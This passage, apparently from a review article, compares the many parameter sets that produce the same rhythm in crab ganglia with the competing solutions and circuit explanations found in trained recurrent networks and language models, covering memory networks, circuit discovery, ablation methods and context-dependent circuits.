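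In one task, the network had to remember an angle. Standard networks stored it as a position on a ring of fixed points. In the first alternative network, the activity kept rotating during the delay, but the researchers could still work out the angle from it. This network did worse than the standard ones when the delay was short, and considerably better when the delay was long and the input very noisy. The standard networks generally did better under the conditions they had trained on. The study had only two alternatives per task, so it shows that ordinary training misses some working solutions, but not how many.

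These findings seem to conflict with the differences that Huang and colleagues measured because the two groups used different standards of comparison. Huang and colleagues found that the distances between networks were large compared with the variation inside one network. Qian and Pehlevan used the same measure of dynamics and also found some differences among their standard networks, but these were small compared with the distance to the alternatives. Similarly, whether crabs' phases vary a lot or a little depends on what they are compared with.

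Animals may also use solutions that ordinary training rarely reaches. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds, depending on a cue. Assuming that the brain stores accumulated evidence as a position along a line of stable states, they derived three ways to give the relevant feature more weight. Two change the signals that reach the decision circuit, and the third changes how the circuit responds to them. Rats that performed the task about equally well used different mixtures of the three. Networks trained by gradient descent occupied only a small part of the range that fitted the data, although the researchers could construct working networks throughout it. A population of trained networks could therefore vary less than animals do.

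### Efficient and robust memories

The simplicity bias is easier to understand in a task that researchers can analyse mathematically. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a network that receives a brief pulse of size $z$ and must output $z$ after a delay $\tau$. Without the tanh, its activity $x$ and output $y$ follow

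$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y = c^{\top}x,$$

where $u(t)$ is the pulse, $b$ contains the input weights, and $c$ contains the output weights, scaled to length 1. Without $W$, all activity would decay with a time constant of 1.

The smallest weights that solve the task have the form $W = \alpha\,cc^{\top}$ and $b = \beta c$. This $W$ has *rank 1*, meaning that everything it feeds back lies along a single pattern of activity. Here that pattern is $c$, and $W$ feeds back a fraction $\alpha$ of the amount present. The pattern then decays at rate $1 - \alpha$ instead of 1, and the output is correct after the delay if $\beta = e^{(1-\alpha)\tau}$. The table gives the results for a delay of 5. The weight cost is $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$, and the activity cost is the squared activity added up over time for a pulse of size 1, or $\beta^2/(2(1-\alpha))$.

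| Feedback, α | Input strength, β | Weight cost | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 22,026 | 11,013 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 149 | 148 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 55 |

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight cost falls towards its minimum of 2. The activity cost eventually rises, because the memory lasts long after the network has used it.

Gradient descent from very small weights leads to a rank-1 solution because each set of weights shapes the others. Early in training, each step moves $b$ towards $c$, moves $c$ towards $b$, and adds a multiple of $cb^{\top}$ to $W$. All three soon line up along one direction. The random initial weights determine that direction, so two networks can have quite different weights and still use the same mechanism. But for delays longer than 2, plain gradient descent pushes the feedback above 1, and activity grows without limit after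 the response. Qian and Pehlevan obtained the solution with the smallest weights only by capping the feedback at 1.

A network that minimizes activity can instead pass the signal along a chain of units that amplifies it at each step, so activity stays low for most of the delay and peaks near the time of the response. With $N$ units, the activity cost can't be lower than $\tau/N$, and a suitable chain gets down to about $\pi\tau/N$. For 100 units and a delay of 5, such a chain has a cost of about 0.16, far below anything in the table. The chain needs large weights, and its matrix has a high rank because the signal passes through many independent patterns.

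It is also very sensitive to noise. Let $x(t)$ now be the activity that a pulse of size 1 produces, and let $q(t)$ describe how much a small push to each unit at time $t$ would change the final output. Throughout the delay, $q(t)^{\top}x(t) = 1$, because the activity at any moment has to produce the correct output later. If the activity is a tenth as large, the output must be at least ten times as sensitive to pushes in some direction, including random ones. Over the whole delay, this gives

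$$E_x E_q \geq \tau^2,$$

where $E_x$ is the activity cost and $E_q$ is the sensitivity to noise. The 100-unit chain must have a sensitivity of at least 25/0.16, or about 160.

Tanh networks showed a similar trade-off. Those with small weights stored the stimulus in stable fixed points, while those with very low activity stored it without stable fixed points and were more sensitive to noise.

Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to match a signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a left or right cue. They then compared the networks' predictions with recordings from a later part of the trial that they had left out of training. Networks that strongly favoured either small weights or low activity predicted these recordings poorly, and those in between did better. The networks also needed noise during training to hold the memory through unexpectedly long delays. For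 this task and brain area, at least, the solution with the smallest weights is a poor model of the animals. Qian and Pehlevan caution that real neurons may regulate their activity towards a baseline rather than keep it as low as possible.

### Trained networks and crab ganglia compared

| | Crab ganglia | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Maximal conductances, often severalfold | Weights, including whether a connection excites or inhibits |
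| What stays the same | Neuron types and the wiring diagram | Usually the number of units, the task and the training method |
| What selects among solutions | Evolution, development and feedback from activity | The loss, the starting weights, the training method and any penalties |
| How researchers judge sameness | Order and phases of the bursts | Error below a chosen threshold |

Trained networks can differ from one another in more ways than healthy crabs do. In healthy crabs, PD inhibits LP and only the strength of the inhibition varies, whereas even the best-matching units in two trained networks may have connections of opposite sign. Variation among trained networks is therefore weak evidence about how much crabs can vary within their fixed wiring.

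Both self-regulation in model neurons and training in networks can produce patterns that the task doesn't require. Self-regulation produced correlations between conductances. Gradient descent from small weights produces rank-1 memories, although a high-rank chain also solves the task. A researcher who saw only the solutions produced by one of these processes could easily mistake such a pattern for a requirement.

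A stricter definition of the behaviour can make the activity more uniform while the parameters stay diverse. When Stolting and Beer required only the pyloric firing order, their evolved circuits produced eight of the ten kinds of rhythm that met the definition. When they also required realistic timing, every circuit produced the same kind of rhythm, but the parameters remained diverse. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues trained networks on harder tasks, the networks' dynamics became more alike but their weights did not.

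### Where the comparison fails

Separately trained networks start from independent random weights, but crabs are related to each other. They inherit genes that evolution has already selected, and probably similar rules for regulating their ion channels. Two crabs may therefore resemble each other because of shared ancestry, even where the task would allow them to differ. Any resemblance between networks trained from separate random starts must come from the task, the network design or the training method.

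A crab has to keep eating as it grows, so its ganglion must also keep working while its neurons get larger and replace their channels. A network, by contrast, can perform badly throughout most of its training because researchers use only the final version.

A trained network's weights usually stay fixed after training, whereas a crab's neurons keep adjusting their conductances in response to their activity. This regulation could move the neurons away from a set of conductances that works. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the error, and Qian and Pehlevan (2025) note that such training methods seem to have little in common with how biological circuits learn.

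The proportion of networks that reach a given solution depends heavily on how researchers train them. Turner and colleagues found that one type of solution, which none of their 400 standard networks reached on the interval task, was the most common when they used a different network design. We therefore cannot use these proportions to estimate how common a solution would be among crabs.

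## Competing circuit explanations of one trained model

Researchers can reach different explanations of even a single trained network, although they know all its weights. Most of this work is on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

### Making and testing a circuit explanation

Modern language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. All these components read from the residual stream and add their output to it, so each can affect any component in a later layer. Researchers represent this as a graph with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, an old model that many of these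 studies still use, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and about 32,500 edges.

A *circuit explanation* is a claim that a small part of this graph produces a particular behaviour. The most common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The model should rank "Mary" above "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

To test a component, the experimenter also needs a prompt that lacks the crucial cue, for example one in which no name appears twice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupt run uses the altered one. In the patch run, the experimenter repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's activation, meaning its output, with its activation from the other. The component is necessary if a corrupt activation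 spoils the clean run, and sufficient if a clean activation rescues the corrupt run.

An *ablation* removes or overwrites a component to see what changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses four ways of overwriting an activation:

| Intervention | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a separate set of prompts |
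| Resampling | Its value on a different prompt |
| Patching | Its value on a source prompt chosen for the purpose |

A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the full model's behaviour, to a stated tolerance, while the experimenter ablates everything else. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, score this as

$$F = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{corrupt}}{m_{clean} - m_{corrupt}},$$

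where $m$ is the margin by which the right kind of answer outscores the wrong kind. If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 3 when only the circuit carries clean activations, the circuit scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupt margins are close. In an example from Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, those margins were −0.04 and −0.16, and a circuit with a margin of 0.10 scored 2.15, as if it had recovered more than twice the model's performance.

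Nobody can test every subset of 32,500 edges, so researchers use search programs. Some remove edges one at a time and keep those that matter. Others estimate every edge's effect at once from gradients, or use gradient descent to learn an on-off switch for each edge.

### Every circuit in a very small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoided the search problem by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

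They first looked for circuits and found 85 different ones that still gave the right answer every time with the rest of the model removed. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.3 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes AND. Both interpretations discard information, because the neuron has three activation levels. "It adds up the inputs" would describe this neuron better than either gate, so some of the ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be a gate.

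Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They searched for groups of neurons that matched each intermediate step of two such algorithms. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

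As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

The counts exaggerate how many mechanisms there are. A perfect circuit does not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be other circuits with an unneeded connection added. The matches to two different algorithms are more troubling, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps. Preferring sparser explanations did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network.

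### Circuits in GPT-2 that share few edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in a real language model. They used a strict test, in which a circuit has to perform the task alone while every other edge carries zero. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with the loss

$$L = L_{fidelity} + \lambda_s L_{sparsity} + \lambda_c L_{complete} + \lambda_o L_{overlap}.$$

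The first term rewards good performance and the second rewards using few edges. The third rewards circuits whose *complement*, meaning all the edges outside the circuit, fails at the task. The last term is new and penalizes edges that earlier circuits already use. On the IOI task, the search produced these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
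| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of all the edges that either one uses. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with at least 91 per cent accuracy overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent. Without the overlap penalty, two IOI circuits from different random starts overlapped by 18.5 per cent.

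The failure of A's complement (the edges outside A) does not show that A is the only circuit, though researchers often treat such a failure as evidence that a circuit contains everything the task needs. A's complement performs no better than guessing, yet it contains 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in B, which is perfect alone. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the thousands of other edges in the complement interfere with it.

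Chen and colleagues collected 20 IOI circuits, averaging about 930 edges each, and found only 11 edges that appeared in all of them. They take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy.

The smallest circuit they found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Alone, this circuit gets 86.7 per cent of the prompts right. It feeds only the head's value input, which determines what the head copies. The query and key inputs, which determine which tokens the head reads from, receive nothing from the circuit, so the head must average over the whole prompt. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who introduced the IOI task, had found that this head lowers the scores of names it reads.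 The three-edge circuit probably succeeds by penalizing whichever name appears twice. If so, a circuit can get most answers right without showing how the full model, which can attend to particular names, normally gets them right.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Cutting one edge already breaks the chain, so a second cut should do little more harm if the edges serve only that chain. They must therefore also belong to other routes. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no accurate circuit for IOI as a whole, but they did find accurate circuits when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports that circuits for one version of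 a task often fail on another.

Earlier work found components that take over after an ablation. Wang and colleagues described backup heads in GPT-2 that do little until an experimenter ablates the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation by later layers and called it the hydra effect. Chen and colleagues argue that their competing circuits are different because they are all active in normal operation. Their test shows what each circuit can do when every other edge is set to zero. That never happens in normal use, so the test does not establish their claim.

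### A theorem about competing circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why such circuits exist. It assumes that the output changes roughly linearly as a researcher removes edges. The effect of a circuit $C$ is then a sum with one term per edge,

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e,$$

where $s_e$ lists the edge's effect on each relevant output score for each test prompt.

The proof divides the space of possible sums into boxes of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box, so their effects differ by at most $\delta$. If one box contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so some pair must share few edges. The last step assumes that the model's top answer always leads by at least $\gamma$, so changing every score by less than $\gamma/2$ cannot alter it. Two circuits whose scores are that close to the full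 model's must therefore give the same answers as the model.

Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but they could agree on wrong answers. The theorem assumes that circuits stay close to the full model, which is most of what has to be proved. The counting can also fail. The proof's simplified version of GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable edges, so it has at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Each number in $S(C)$ at least doubles the proof's upper limit on the number of boxes. With one number per prompt, 156 prompts are enough to make that limit as large as the number of circuits, and the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits will share a box. The case for competing circuits in language models therefore depends on the experiments.

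### All subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz examined much smaller groups, each with 12 neurons inside MLP blocks. Each group has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so he could test them all. He based these experiments on a demonstration by the company Goodfire, whose researchers removed 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

Yavuz asked a model two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. For each question, he selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer "flips" if the model then scores Simba above Scar.

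| Model | Questions | All 12 neurons flip the answer | Two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of those 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of those 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of those 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. A few of the selected neurons were often enough to flip one, and the smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question.

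Two separate subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without being two mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of the 12 neurons, when patched, reduces the lead by 0.6. Patching any six then flips the answer, so either half of the group can do it. If the lead were 4 points and the neurons did exactly the same thing, flipping the answer would take seven of them, so no two separate subsets could both do it.

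Yavuz's measurements fit this picture fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, although a group's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the analysis exploratory. He identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model would write.

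In an experiment on a different model, Qwen3-0.6B, the result depended heavily on the ablation method. The model had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz resampled the same 12 neurons, replacing their activations with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed.

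The two results are compatible because the neurons' activations barely varied between questions. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model depends on this steady output, but it apparently carries no information about which country the question concerns. Similarly, the crab's CabPK rhythm depends on CabPK, but a constant dose cannot set the timing of LG's bursts.

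### Evidence for a necessary core

Some studies find that a few edges matter far more than the rest. Punzo and colleagues studied how four language models predict whether a living or non-living noun comes next, such as a person after "The victim was examined by the" or a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". Faithful circuits for this task contained 2 to 13 per cent of the edges, but ablating just the 20 most important edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model.

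The researchers then ablated more than 100 other sets of 20 edges, drawn from the next 180 in the ranking, and none of these ablations reduced faithfulness below 0.58. They also removed the top 20 edges and searched again for a backup circuit, but found none with a faithfulness above 0.06. They still decline to call their circuits unique, because a different search objective or a much larger set of edges might reveal an alternative.

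A necessary core is not always specific to its task. One of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP block, which may well be needed for many other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six tasks in five models and found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were rarely task-specific. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits with one search method, and by 5.4 points more with another. To find out whether the 20 edges are specific to living and non-living nouns, an experimenter would have to ablate them during unrelated tasks.

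Competing circuits can also have edges in common. Wu and Barez compared a general IOI circuit with the circuits they found for one randomly chosen IOI prompt and variants of it. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. The comparison covers only one prompt and its variants, and Wu and Barez call it preliminary.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide broader evidence from 75 circuits, which they extracted from five models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Some prompts used common tokens and others rare ones. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, which made them look specialized, but edges found with only one kind of token also helped with the other. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token produced different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99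 per cent of circuit performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The tests showed that the circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure, so the result for the copying task is good evidence that circuits with different edges can be the same mechanism.

### Training a model to have small circuits

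Researchers can train a model whose circuits are more likely to be compact, instead of searching for a compact circuit in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks with everything else set to its average activation. At equal performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Ablating only a task's circuit severely reduced performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

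One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, each as small as a single neuron, and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

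Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close nested lists wrongly. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than faithfulness alone, because the researchers had not used this failure to find the circuit.

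A compact circuit is not necessarily unique. Even the bracket circuit had some redundancy, as a few nodes that seemed to do the same job were merged. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so training them is unlikely to produce the most capable models.

### The model, the test and the level of description

The non-uniqueness comes partly from the model itself, since backup heads can compensate for ablated ones and many neurons push an answer in the same direction. But the number of circuits a researcher finds also depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues ran one search method on the IOI task with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34 per cent when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, but by only 6.4 per cent when they just had to favour the right name.

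The search method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The average overlap was 0.23 when two methods were applied to the same task, and 0.56 when one method was applied to two different tasks.

Whether two circuits look different depends on the level of description. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B overlap by only 4.1 per cent in their edges but 64.2 per cent in their nodes. (Each contains about 70 per cent of all the nodes, so random selections of that size would overlap by about half.) Li and Subramani found a similar contrast when they compared circuits for individual prompts. In the median case, components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up 88.6 per cent of a prompt's circuit, compared with 3.9 per cent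 for individual neurons. However, the neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, so neither level is simply the right one.

On this evidence, the test and the level of description account for most of the disagreement. A fixed model performs one computation on a given prompt, and researchers can record every step of it. But the question of which small part would be enough on its own can still have many correct answers. Asking how much each part contributed in the intact model is more likely to yield a single answer, although that answer may involve thousands of small contributions.

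The two gastric mill rhythms show that matching output under one condition is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the same is true of circuits in a trained model. Competing circuits therefore need tests that the search did not use to select them. Removing one route at a time is also risky, in the ganglion and in the model.

Circuits A and B describe the same weights, so nothing here corresponds to the variation between crabs. If the two circuits lead to different predictions about the same change to the full model, at least one prediction is wrong, and an experimenter can find out which by making the change.

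## Circuits that change with context in trained networks

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it runs, much as a ganglion's wiring stays fixed while the peptides acting on it change. Researchers usually search for circuits in language models using one kind of prompt at a time. If the same weights can support different functional circuits for different inputs, an explanation based on one kind of prompt may not hold for others.

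### Two units and a context input

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two tanh units, A and B. Each receives its own signal, and a context input can add to either. When the signals and the context are at zero, raising either signal by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1. If the context adds 3 to B's input, raising B's signal by 0.1 changes the output by less than 0.001, because tanh levels off for large inputs. A's signal matters as much as before. Adding 3 to A's input instead would reverse the effect. A researcher tracing the circuit would therefore include only A when the context adds to B, and only B when it adds to A, even though no weight had changed.

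In general, a small change in the input to unit $j$ changes the input to unit $i$ in proportion to

$$w_{ij}\,(1 - r_j^2),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection and $r_j$ is unit $j$'s activity. The bracket is the unit's *gain*, the slope of tanh at its present activity.

A signal that multiplied B's output weight by 0.01 would also make the output insensitive to B, but it wouldn't add a constant to the output. Shifting B adds a constant of about 1, so setting B to zero after the shift would lower the output, even though B carries almost no information then.

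*Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) compares two kinds of context in trained recurrent networks, one acting on the units' excitability and the other on their synapses. Networks with one kind differed from networks with the other in how robust they were and how easily they learned. Networks that combined both were the most robust.

### Networks with a modulator-like signal

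In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues (2021) represented a modulator as a single number that multiplies weights. Their networks learned to respond to the same stimulus in one way normally and in another when every weight was halved. The method also worked when the modulator acted on only a tenth of the units. One network learned nine sets of behaviour, each produced by applying the modulator to a different group of units. Because the networks were trained both with and without the modulator, these experiments show that one set of weights can hold several behaviours, but not that halving the weights of an ordinary network would produce a useful new one.

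The team then trained 29 networks to switch behaviour when the signal multiplied the weights by 9. At intermediate multipliers, which were not used in training, the outputs moved gradually from one behaviour to the other. The multiplier at which the output was halfway between the two behaviours ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 across networks. Like crabs with matching rhythms, the networks differed under conditions between the two in which they had been trained to behave alike.

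Tsuda and colleagues also injected a constant current into the modulated units, which is closer to the shift in the two-unit example. This current, too, could push a network towards its other behaviour. But across 30 networks, sensitivity to the current did not correlate significantly with sensitivity to the modulator, so shifting and scaling are not interchangeable, even though they can change behaviour in similar ways.

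Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, let the modulatory signal change during a trial. A small network reads the inputs and adjusts the recurrent weights of a larger one:

$$W(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(t)\,\ell_k r_k^{\top}.$$

Each term $\ell_k r_k^{\top}$ is a fixed rank-1 weight matrix, and the small network sets each $s_k$ to a value between 0 and 1. In a simplified linear version, $s_k$ controls how long term $k$'s activity pattern lasts, as the feedback strength did in Qian and Pehlevan's memory networks. $s_k$ can change from moment to moment, unlike that feedback strength.

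To test whether modulation alone could produce a new behaviour, the researchers trained the pair of networks on three tasks that required reporting a direction or its opposite. They then froze the larger network and trained only the small one on a fourth task. The modulated network did much better than a low-rank network that had no modulation but had its input weights retrained. But an ordinary full-rank network and an LSTM, a standard design with built-in gates, did about as well as the modulated network when only their input weights were retrained. Old connections can therefore produce a new behaviour when their weights are scaled or when the network receives a suitable input.

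A more recent study of spiking networks, *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks*, used a modulator-like signal for repair. The networks had learned how their neurons' thresholds or time constants should respond to this single global signal. After changes to the synaptic weights, the signal restored accuracy in recurrent networks but not in feedforward ones.

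### Fifteen tasks in one network

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 related tasks and found that silencing a cluster of units impaired only some of the tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo explained this pattern in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), using networks trained on 15 tasks. A rule input specifies the task. It stays on throughout the trial and adds to the units' inputs as the stimulus does.

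The network has a set of fixed points while its inputs are constant, and changing the inputs can move them. It uses a ring of fixed points to remember a direction. To test whether two tasks share such a structure, Driscoll and colleagues blended one task's rule input into the other's in small steps and tracked the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly, the researchers counted the structure as shared. Tasks that required memory of a direction shared a ring, while two tasks with little in common had fixed points that jumped partway through the blend. A jump is weaker evidence that the structures are separate than a smooth path is that they are shared, because a different way of blending the inputs might have avoided the jump.

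Silencing a cluster of units showed that the functional circuit also changes *within* a trial. The cluster mattered only for tasks with a delayed response. In such a task, silencing it hardly affected the network's activity while the stimulus was present, but disrupted the response.

The researchers also taught a 256-unit network a new task by training only the 256 weights of its rule input, one per unit, while its 65,536 recurrent weights stayed fixed. Earlier training on two tasks that contained the necessary parts worked about as well as training on all 14 others. Without one of those parts, learning was slow and unreliable. Even large networks without noise reused parts, so a shortage of units does not explain the reuse.

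Later work supports reuse but also shows how hard it is to establish. In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026), a network with a task input had similar dynamics across all pairs of five movement tasks. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) applies a faster method to a 15-task network and detects changes between memory and response, but cautions that proving reuse would still require analyzing each task separately.

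### Four rhythms from one set of weights

None of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks led to a sustained rhythm, so they are a poor match for the STG. Yutaka Yamaguti and Shota Nakamura studied a closer case in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (May 2026). They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch among four frequency bands: theta (4 to 7 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13), beta (14 to 29) and gamma (30 to 50). A pulse lasting a tenth of a second signaled which rhythm to produce, and the network then had to sustain it for more than four seconds without further input.

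Training adjusted the weights and each unit's time constant, which sets how quickly the unit responds. The loss depended only on how much of the power in the units' average activity fell in the correct band, so individual units could do anything that produced the right average.

The networks switched rhythms in three ways, often using more than one. The first was changing which units were active. Most units took part in theta, while a few fast units dominated gamma. Yamaguti and Nakamura tested this by holding a tenth of the units at their average activity, which removed their oscillation but kept their steady output. The table shows the median share of power remaining in the target band.

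| Units held constant | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slowest 10% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Theta largely or completely disappeared whichever tenth they held constant. When they set the slow units to zero instead, beta and gamma also weakened, because the network had lost the slow units' steady output. An experimenter who used only zero ablation might have concluded that the slow units' oscillations helped generate gamma.

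That steady output matters because of the second mechanism, a shift in the average activity of units across the network. As in the two-unit example, the shift changes each unit's gain and therefore the effective strength of its connections. In one network that used many of the same units for beta and gamma, activity tended to oscillate at 27.7 cycles per second near one average and at 34.4 near the other. Changing only the gains, with the weights fixed, moved the frequency smoothly from the beta to the gamma band. The detailed analysis covers one representative case, so it does not show how many of the 20 networks relied on this mechanism.

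The third mechanism is cancellation. If half the units rise while the other half fall, their average stays flat. When switching from alpha to beta, 13 networks kept the alpha oscillation in their units but rearranged its timing so that it cancelled out in the output. The other seven suppressed the oscillation in the units. In one of the 13, the units' alpha oscillations roughly doubled in size on average, even though alpha had vanished from the output.

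Yamaguti and Nakamura compare this variety to degeneracy in biological circuits. The 13 networks and the 7 resemble crabs that produce one rhythm by different means, and the three mechanisms within a network resemble the several ways a modulator can alter a ganglion. But the rhythms are the same only by a loose standard, since 31 and 49 cycles per second both count as gamma. Cancellation also depends on averaging all the units, so it would be much less useful to a crab, whose LP and PY neurons drive different muscles and whose opposite bursts therefore do not cancel.

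### One task, several mechanisms in language models

A search for a circuit in a language model usually averages each edge's importance over all the prompts in a dataset. This assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao examined that assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026).

They first mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for a circuit on each task and on an equal mixture, keeping the top 5 per cent of edges each time:

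| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit mostly combines two separate circuits, even though it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Only 28 per cent of its edges appeared in both single-task circuits, while 70 per cent appeared in just one. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

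Next they varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of a single task. They checked whether each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 136 pairs, across four tasks and three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

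These totals reflect entity binding more than tasks in general, because entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because the circuit that transfers may contain the other mechanism plus something more, or the two mechanisms may only overlap.

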